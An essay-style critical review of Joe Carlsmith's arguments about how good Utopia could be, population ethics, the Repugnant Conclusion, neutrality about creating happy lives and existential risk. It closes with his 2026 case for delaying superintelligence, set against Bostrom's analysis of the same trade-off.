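Our best experiences come close to proving that life can be that good, since whatever has happened is possible. Carlsmith thinks love, music and dancing are enough to show this, and he doesn't rely on drugs or mystical visions because people suspect that such experiences are fake. But these examples only show that moments can be this good. Bostrom's correspondent admits that we are not built for lasting bliss, and a joy that depends on contrast with the days around it might fade if it were permanent.

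Many peak experiences feel like seeing the truth. Carlsmith quotes William James on the other forms of consciousness that lie close to our ordinary one. The quote comes from a passage about nitrous oxide, where James reported that the deep truths people seem to grasp under the gas tend to turn into nonsense as it wears off. Carlsmith says his argument does not require peak experiences to reveal anything, which is right if their value lies in the joy. But if it lies partly in the insight, a brain that produced more of the feeling might not produce more of what makes these experiences valuable.

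The claim about brain chemistry also has good evidence behind it, including the familiar effects of strong coffee and depression. This evidence shows that experience is sensitive to small changes, but not how much better it could get. Similarly, a slight turn of a tuning peg changes a guitar string's pitch a great deal, but the string breaks if it is tightened too far.

Carlsmith's argument relies on physical facts about the brain. A human brain has some 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, roughly a million times slower than light. Bigger and faster minds therefore seem physically possible, but it is a conjecture that their experiences would be better. In support, Carlsmith points to the differences between ants, mice, monkeys and humans. A larger brain does seem to make things like music and jokes possible, though it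 is less obvious that our happiest moments are happier than a dog's.

The most doubtful step is the claim that we would value going further. Carlsmith says that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values are "small", so that we do not or cannot care about experiences much deeper or more intense than our own. Someone might want their own children and a garden, and see a planet-sized mind as no improvement. Carlsmith expects Utopia to be strange but recognisable, and thinks we would find in it the same thing that startled us when we first fell in love. This is a hope about what we would think after changing enormously, and nobody can test it yet.

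The more modest conclusion that life could be much better than it is now requires hardly any of these conjectures. On Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg described a study in which researchers interrupted people at random moments and asked whether they would want that moment on a playlist of experiences to repeat forever after they died. About 70% of the time, they said no. Lives in which that figure was 10% would be a huge improvement, even if no moment was better than the best ones people have now. But Carlsmith makes the stronger claim that we have experienced only a tiny part of how good life can be, and that claim requires the conjectures to be true.

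### Whether a repaired world would be nearly as good

If our values are small, a world with its obvious problems fixed might already contain most of what we could ever want. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call a world like this "common-sense utopia" in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this world would probably still lack most of the achievable value, though it is natural to think that little could be better.

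Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's value using gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could feasibly reach scores 1. If common-sense utopia scores 0.5, then having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future scores more than 0.5. Most of us would much prefer a certain common-sense utopia to the coin toss, which suggests that it is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious.

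One of their arguments is that a single hidden flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. People might fill the world with blissful machines when friendship and achievement are what matter, or make the opposite mistake. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 scored by one at the 99.9th percentile.

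This result depends almost entirely on multiplying the five factors. If we average them instead, the same comparison gives about two thirds, and the good future counts as mostly great. To support multiplying, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future to a person's life. They suggest that someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in well-being to the median person than to those who do well in every respect. That is plausible for some misfortunes, but others, such as having no ear for music, take something away from a life and leave the rest intact.

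Their other argument considers theories of value one by one. On an unbounded theory, value can grow without limit, and on the plausible versions it grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. This argument is about quantity, so it doesn't bear on Carlsmith's claim that life itself could be much better.

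Their suggestion that the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others is more relevant to Carlsmith. They quote Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he really would have. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey result fits Carlsmith's picture of how widely experience can vary, but the respondents were comparing memories, and he says such moments are hard to remember properly.

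On a bounded theory, value approaches a ceiling, and a repaired world might come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded theories do not support this conclusion. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is tiny and still counts roughly in proportion to its size. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose we total them separately, with a limit on each, and one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit. Then one solar system of misery gets halfway to the lower limit, and a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, with misery around just one, would lose half its value.

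We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Then the lone miserable star makes almost no difference, and a repaired world can be nearly as good as any possible world. But this approach also has a strange result. If enough galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, the future is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system makes it mostly great.

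Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that theories favorable to common-sense utopia are few and not very plausible, but the alternatives they prefer are also hard to accept. Someone with an unbounded theory has to say that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Carlsmith's comparisons have a similar implication if we take them as measurements. If Utopia is a thousand times as good as a repaired world, then a 1% chance of Utopia and a 99% chance of extinction is worth ten repaired worlds. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a gamble can be better and still be wrong to take, since other people's lives are at stake. But anyone who thinks the gamble is plainly worse has some reason to suspect that their own values are small.

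Averaging across theories doesn't settle whether common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally among one unbounded theory and two bounded ones. If common-sense utopia scores close to 0 on the first and 0.8 on the other two, the average is about 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly-great future. But this assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three theories, and a different assumption can reverse the conclusion.

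A low score also sounds bleaker than it should. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could be our own world with all the pain removed, and need not be barren or hollow.

### Objections to thinking about Utopia

Carlsmith says that his Utopia involves no special metaphysics, in answer to people who sometimes dismiss the idea as religion in disguise, or the "rapture of the nerds". Unlike heaven, it would be a physical place with scarce resources and quarrels to settle, and it would not last for ever. He still thinks hope, humility and wonder are fitting attitudes towards it, and he is happy to borrow them from religion. The resemblance to religion doesn't show that he is wrong, but it is a reason for care, because people are prone to believe in paradises and it is difficult to check claims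 about one that nobody can comprehend.

A more serious charge is that utopian politics ends in terror. The introduction to *The Open Utopia*, an edition of Thomas More's *Utopia*, lists Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Maoist China among the utopias of the last century. Carlsmith quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that when people start to build paradise, others stand in the way, so the rulers build a little gulag beside Eden. Bostrom's correspondent shares this fear and compares people who seek Utopia to moths.

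Carlsmith replies that we should not be trying to build Utopia now, or even to work out in detail what it would be like. He thinks we should protect the possibility of Utopia and leave those tasks to a much wiser and safer species than we are. MacAskill (2025) makes a similar argument in the introduction to *Better Futures*, the series of essays that includes *No Easy Eutopia*. He writes that committing today to one vision of the future would be a great mistake, and he would rather aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future.

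This only partly answers Kundera. If there is no blueprint for Utopia, nobody can be locked up for dissenting from it. But someone who believes that enormous value depends on preventing a catastrophe could justify cruelty to protect Utopia as easily as to build it. Karnofsky fairly points out that people with strong views about present-day policy are also tempted to let the ends justify the means, and nobody suggests they should stop caring about policy. The safeguard has to come from ethical limits on what we do for the future, which Carlsmith endorses but does not work out in this essay.

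The novelist Ursula Le Guin described the utopian tradition as "Euclidean", "European" and "aggressive". Carlsmith takes from this the worry that dreaming about a better world is greedy and leads people to neglect the earth they live on. He replies that protecting the future means living, loving and working here in the present. This doesn't fully answer the worry. Someone who donates to a charity that tries to prevent a disaster in fifty years, instead of one that treats malaria, is still working in the present, but fewer malaria patients may be treated as a result.

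### Possible, but not therefore likely

Carlsmith says that we could build Utopia with enough patience and wisdom, not that we probably will. Similarly, it is physically possible for everyone to stop fighting wars tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely. MacAskill illustrates how large the gap between a possible future and a likely one can be, using numbers close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future ideal would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%. He is much less sure that anyone knows how to make those futures ideal.

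In July 2025, Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco about one reason the future might go badly even if humanity survives: competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, he grants that human workers eventually won't be able to compete with advanced AI in almost any job. He then supposes that AI systems do the work and faithfully pursue human values, and asks whether competition could still destroy what we care about.

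Sometimes everyone is stuck in a race that nobody wants. For example, several civilisations might rush to settle the galaxy, burning most of what they find to travel faster, even though all of them would rather go slowly. Arms races work the same way. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases because everyone would gain from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to reach and keep.

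Agreement helps much less against rivals who do not mind the waste. The AI researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that good values carry no built-in disadvantage. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can copy every move of an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, and act differently only once the resources are secure. Carlsmith's counterexample is a civilisation of "locusts", who value growth and consumption for their own sake. They would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even paperclips, could match their speed only by destroying it. The locusts also have no reason to agree to slow down, because they value the burning itself.

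Carlsmith admitted that this was a little "cheat-sy", because he had picked the worst rival from the space of all possible values. In less exotic cases, people who are willing to lie, exploit workers, or act without stopping to think may beat people who aren't.

One commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, and so that ignoring the locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value. Others doubted this, because the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Defence also protects locusts when they arrive first, which they are good at doing.

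A world of locusts might not be worthless. The locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build good spaceships, and if any intelligent mind that reflects on itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Carlsmith compares their world to nature, which some people love and others find appalling. Competition also produced us, and we are glad it did. But in a later podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, he imagines a small fish that creates a bigger fish, which eats it. A middle-sized fish can be glad the process produced middle-sized fish and still want it to stop there. Bostrom's apes had a similar reason to want evolution to stop with them, since the apes that did not become human have gained very little from our arrival.

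Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least when it involves locusts. That might mean forbidding anyone to create beings with such values, or limiting space settlement, population growth and weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. A power strong enough to do all this could become a tyranny. It could also behave like an old guild, keeping newcomers out while its own work gets worse.

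On ForeCast, Carlsmith said he had come to dislike the word "locust" because calling people locusts makes them enemies. He does not want to preserve today's morals, or even today's biology, and he calls today's civilisation minus cancer a "very minimum bar" for a good future. Learning and moral progress have so far depended partly on competition between people and ideas, so ending that competition could prevent the changes he hopes for. When someone at the talk pointed out that liberal democracies already put targeted limits on capitalism, he agreed that his answer, the right mix of control from above and freedom from below, was not very different, and said that the true take is sometimes "kind of boring".

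## From happy lives and Utopia to concern about existential risk

None of these futures, good or bad, will happen if humanity dies out first. *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* combines this with Carlsmith's two earlier claims, that wonderful lives are worth creating and that future lives could be far better than ours. If both are true, a catastrophe that prevents all those lives would be an enormous loss. But for existential risk to be a priority, several more claims must also be true, and Carlsmith defends only some of them.

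| Claim | Carlsmith's support for it |
|---|---|
| Creating happy lives is worthwhile | The neutrality essay |
| Future lives could be extremely good | *Actually possible* |
| There could be very many of them | Rough estimates, some of them Bostrom's |
| Their value adds up | No separate argument |
| The future is good in expectation | An assumption, following Ord |
| The future is at risk now | An assumption, following Ord |
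| People today can lower the risk | An assumption, following Ord |

Carlsmith admits that the last three assumptions are "granting a lot". Ord calls our time "the Precipice", because we are developing technologies that could destroy all our potential before we are mature enough to handle them. Carlsmith is writing for someone who believes the whole picture and says "meh", and he doesn't try to persuade people who doubt it. He suggests that a hesitation they can't explain may reflect sensible uncertainty about the facts.

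### How many lives there could be

The cautious estimate assumes that everyone stays on Earth. If the planet supports ten billion people per century and stays habitable for a hundred million years, or a million centuries, then 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁶ people will live here, about a million times as many as are alive today. Carlsmith thinks Earth may stay habitable for several hundred million years.

Carlsmith is more interested in a future in which our descendants settle other stars. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Carlsmith supposes that this lasts a hundred billion years, or 10⁹ lifetimes of a century each, and gets 10³² lives. In 2014, Bostrom estimated that digital minds spread across the whole accessible universe could live the equivalent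 of 10⁵⁸ human lives. All the larger figures assume that no other intelligent species is already using the stars.

With numbers this large, the most speculative assumption can determine the conclusion. Even if the digital future had only a one in 10¹⁸ chance, it would contribute 10⁴⁰ expected lives, 100 million times as many as a future certain to contain 10³². Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to suspect that moral reasoning with such numbers will go wrong, and he says the case for reducing existential risk doesn't have to rely on them. But he also thinks it would be a mistake to ignore a possibility just because it is unthinkably large.

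Carlsmith treats a count of human lives as a flawed lower bound on what is at stake. Human lives are a convenient unit because we have some idea what a good one is worth, but the best future may consist of things we are in no position to understand. An ape that tried to value human civilisation in bananas would have the same problem. The count is a lower bound because our descendants could fill the available space with happy human lives if they found no better use for it.

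This makes it a lower bound on what they could achieve, not on what they will achieve. Carlsmith's locusts might settle every star in the supercluster and still fall far short of it. The same gap between "could" and "will" weakens his answer to people who picture the cosmic future as cold, metallic and uniform. He replies that if they dislike one version, the people of the future "can just make a better one". They can, but in taking the future to be good in expectation, he has already partly assumed that they would.

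### Looking back from the far future

Carlsmith thinks many careful arguments for longtermism grow out of a simpler "holy sh**" reaction. The future could hold an immense amount of life, and that life could be amazing. All of it depends on one fragile planet, whose inhabitants have nuclear weapons and about a century and a half of experience with serious technology. He thinks anyone who accepts the facts should feel something like this reaction, but still be cautious in deciding what to do about it.

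To make the reaction easier to feel, Carlsmith imagines that humanity survives and spreads through the stars, and that its distant descendants study the 21st century. They run history backwards, like a film of an enormous tree shrinking to a seed, and arrive at a single planet. Everything they know and love, including whatever they have in place of friendships, dances and funerals, once depended on some ten billion people who "barely noticed".

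Carlsmith hopes these descendants would feel "shared reality" with anyone in our time who saw what was at stake. He means the feeling of discovering that a writer from the past saw the world as you do. Seneca wrote nearly two thousand years ago that a single lifetime was too short to study the sky, and that knowledge would unfold over long ages. Carlsmith wants to tell him he got the basic picture right. The feeling is more personal with Walt Whitman, who in "Crossing Brooklyn Ferry" tells people who will make the same crossing a hundred years later that he thought about them long before they were born. Carlsmith imagines longtermists looking forward, their descendants looking back, and their eyes meeting.

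Carlsmith calls all this a mix of thought experiment and fantasy, not a forecast or an argument. Future people may not share our narratives at all. They would also see our vanity and the effort we spent preventing disasters that were never going to happen.

We can still use the image to test whether someone's "meh" is consistent. If we learned that one more bad winter would have wiped out our ancestors, most of us would feel that a great deal had been at stake, including everyone we love. Someone who feels this about the past but nothing about the future should be able to explain the difference. They might answer that the people we love exist and our descendants don't yet, which leads back to the dispute about Wilbur and Michael. The image doesn't settle that dispute, because a believer in neutrality can agree that the descendants would be glad to exist.

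The image is also selective. Carlsmith mentions that people in a bad future might find our hopes naive or tragic, but he doesn't describe a scene from their perspective. If the far future were full of misery, its inhabitants might look back at the same planet and wish that someone had failed. The image vividly shows how much depends on us, but it isn't evidence that the future will be good.

Carlsmith's view of morality explains why he would write something like this. On Clearer Thinking, he discussed the philosopher Peter Singer's famous case of a child drowning in a pond, whom you can save only by ruining your clothes. Singer thinks many of us are in a similar position with the world's poor. Carlsmith finds the case powerful, but says it can lead people to treat "morality as taxes." They see it as something outside them that takes a share of what they care about, and they wonder how little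 they can get away with giving.

Carlsmith prefers a different story, in which you are on a walk you have looked forward to all week and notice a commotion far off by a river. The light is fading, so you keep going. Later you learn that a man trapped there under machinery drowned in front of his family, and that one more person might have been able to free him. Carlsmith's reaction is to wish he had gone to the river. He would gladly trade the walk for the man's life, and he hardly considers whether he broke a rule. He calls this attitude wholehearted. The descendants in his essay appeal to it by urging us to be careful without accusing us of anything.

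When Carlsmith first posted the river story, a commenter objected that the walker feels no guilt only because he didn't know what was happening. If a bystander with binoculars had told him that a man was drowning, the case would be like Singer's pond. Another reader imagined finding someone in trouble on every walk, and expected to end up resenting it. These objections seem right about guilt. Wholeheartedness does not make the demands smaller, and Carlsmith doesn't say it does; he keeps a place for obligation too. But wholeheartedness may help people look at a problem they would otherwise avoid. That matters for existential risk, which is easy never to think about.

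### Whether the value of lives adds up

Even if we feel that the future is immense, we still need a way to compare one immense future with another. The simplest rule is the total view, on which the better population is the one with more total well-being. On this view, a population of two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each (two trillion in total) is better than a population of ten billion with a well-being of 100 each (one trillion in total). The total view therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

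When Spencer Greenberg raised the problem, Carlsmith called it one of the most serious objections to his kind of view and then gave a stronger version of it. His barely happy creatures are lizards basking in a lukewarm sun. He pointed out that their world could also contain a hell of any size and still have the higher total, as long as it had enough lizards. With ten billion people in hell at −100 each and three trillion lizards at 1 each, the total is two trillion, twice that of the ten billion happy people. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, MacAskill considers it the strongest objection to the view he favours.

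A more extreme version makes the hell certain and the lizards very unlikely. Carlsmith replied that such examples combine several objections, and that the last one is really about tiny chances of huge benefits. He is right to separate them, but that last objection still applies to anyone who relies on a minute chance of 10⁵⁸ lives.

His own partial reply is that people round the value of the lizards down to zero. He suggests replacing them with a creature one would feel some pull to create, such as a puppy frolicking in the grass, before asking how much a zillion of them could outweigh. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that opposition to it rests on a bare intuition, which several distorting factors may have influenced. If we round small goods down to zero, our intuitions about huge numbers of them are weak evidence.

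The puppies help with the original conclusion but much less with the version that includes hell, because nobody who objects to that version has rounded the hell down. Most people who adore puppies would still refuse to have someone tortured to create more of them. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) argues from intuitively plausible principles that some suffering is so bad that no amount of well-being can make up for it. One of his main premises rejects the mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any number of hellish lives, enough very slightly bad lives would be worse. Anyone who wants to keep that premise has to give up one of the others or accept that the lizards can never outweigh the hell.

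This matters more to Carlsmith's case than the original conclusion does. Reducing the risk of extinction means choosing between a good future and no future, and the lizards are not one of the options. But any civilisation spread over billions of stars will probably contain some terrible suffering. If nothing can compensate for suffering that deep, the future could be bad on balance even if nearly everyone in it is happy, and the assumption that it is good in expectation fails.

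The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that we can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by being neutral about creating happy people, because the same puzzle arises within one life. A life with enough drab but barely pleasant moments would contain more total well-being than a century in utopia, but few of us would choose it. Being neutral about extra moments of life doesn't solve the puzzle, since it would make an early death harmless. We need some other way to trade quality against quantity, and if we find one, we can probably use it for populations too.

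Chappell mentions two candidates. On variable value views, extra lives add less value as the population grows. On critical range views, a life improves the world only if it is well above barely worth living, and lives within the range are neutral. Broome's greediness objection would seem to apply again to those neutral lives. Either view would let Carlsmith keep his claim about wonderful lives, but variable value views would undermine some of his arithmetic, because if each new life is worth less than the last, 10³² lives may be only slightly better than 10¹⁶.

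### Whether neutrality leaves room for concern about extinction

*Against neutrality about creating happy lives* leaves the ethics of extinction open, and Chappell offers arguments that Carlsmith could have added. If creating happy people is neutral, the prospect of utopia is no better than that of a barren, lifeless rock, and a good enough party for everyone now alive would outweigh the loss of all future generations. Anyone who finds that acceptable can imagine that Cleopatra threw the party two thousand years ago and that they were never born. Chappell adds that neutrality even leaves utopia "on a par" with the world of barely good lives, rather than better.

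Cleopatra's party sounds outrageous partly because we picture ourselves losing something, but if she had gone ahead, we would never have existed to lose it. A believer in neutrality can also point out that most people alive today badly want humanity to continue, and that these wishes still count under neutrality. The rock is as good as utopia only if existing people lose nothing when it comes about. Chappell's comparison is therefore a strong objection to neutrality as a complete account of why extinction would be bad, but we can infer little from it about how much a believer in neutrality will worry about extinction in practice.

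The most obvious worry is that a catastrophe would kill us. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths, which is ample reason to act whatever one thinks of future people. But Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and an appeal to deaths cannot explain why that is important. It also implies that a disaster that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of us, and that nothing is wrong with a world where everyone peacefully stops having children.

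Johann Frick, whose conditional account of our reasons supports neutrality, considers a different explanation in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017). On this view, humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and we respond properly to that value by sustaining humanity. One might feel the same way about a language or a species of whale without thinking that there should be as many speakers or whales as possible.

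It is harder to say what has to survive. *‘Humanity’* reports that Frick imagines successive generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that any earlier one existed. The species continues, but much of what we mean by humanity is gone. *‘Humanity’* objects that the word then seems to name a corporate entity separate from the people in it. So it isn't clear that 10⁵⁸ digital lives, one of Carlsmith's larger numbers, would continue anything Frick wants to preserve. Frick's reason also doesn't obviously get stronger as the population grows. If ten billion people can keep humanity going on Earth, we may have no further reason to fill the Virgo Supercluster.

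In *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from things we already value. He lists reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity, and gives beneficence a smaller role. Greaves, reviewing the book, explains that reasons of interest arise because many of our activities would lose value if humanity ended soon after us. For example, someone who spends forty years on a dictionary presumably expects people to go on using it. Reasons of valuation arise because valuing something involves wanting it to last. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us for their world, and we depend on them for part of the point of what we do.

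Scheffler intends this as an alternative to a broadly utilitarian account, which he thinks presents concern for the future as only a moral duty driven by sympathy. Here he is surprisingly close to Carlsmith, whose river story and fondness for Whitman also begin with what people already love. They differ on how strange the future may be. Scheffler's reasons depend on what he calls a conservative disposition to preserve things, so they give us most reason to care about descendants who keep up our songs and sciences, while Carlsmith's sublime Utopia may contain little that we would recognise.

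So someone can fear extinction without rejecting neutrality, and Carlsmith agrees that existential risk looks important from several perspectives. Under neutrality, however, the reason to prevent extinction doesn't get stronger as the number of future happy lives grows. Someone who accepts neutrality can want humanity to last for a very long time, but has no reason, for the new people's own sake, to prefer 10³² happy lives to 10¹⁶.

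### Future people and the cost of delaying AI

Carlsmith returned to the subject of future generations in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published in March 2026. In the essay, he considers how long a well-coordinated world would wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safe, but also delays its benefits, which might include much longer lives.

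Bostrom had recently studied this trade-off from the point of view of people now alive. Some of them die every year, so they should accept another year of delay only if it lowers their risk of dying from superintelligence by more than their risk of dying from something else that year. He concluded that once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, a pause of more than a few years would rarely be in these people's interest. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people here would be "a morally glaring omission", and he runs a similar calculation for civilisation as a whole.

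He puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million annual deaths among eight billion people. For existential catastrophes that don't involve AI, he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, which is somewhat above Ord's estimate of 6%. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.5%, and that safe superintelligence would remove both of the other risks. People now alive should not wait, because the delay would reduce their risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points but expose them to another year's 0.75% risk of death. Civilisation as a whole should wait, since the same reduction outweighs the 0.1% risk of a non-AI catastrophe during that year.

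The second calculation comes out the same whether the future holds 10¹⁶ people or 10⁵⁸, because delay and haste both risk losing that same future. The number of future people matters only when their interests conflict with those of people now alive, as they do in this example.

Carlsmith concludes that an ideal world would wait at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, especially if it gave future generations the weight he thinks they deserve. He is less sure about the real world, where an international pause might concentrate power or help authoritarian governments catch up. He also warns advocates of a pause against demanding something like proof of safety, because other risks continue during a pause. His biggest doubt about the ideal case concerns the 0.1% risk from each year of delay, which would rise if weaker AI systems made it easier to engineer a pandemic. He guesses that the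 first gains from safety research would still be worth the wait.
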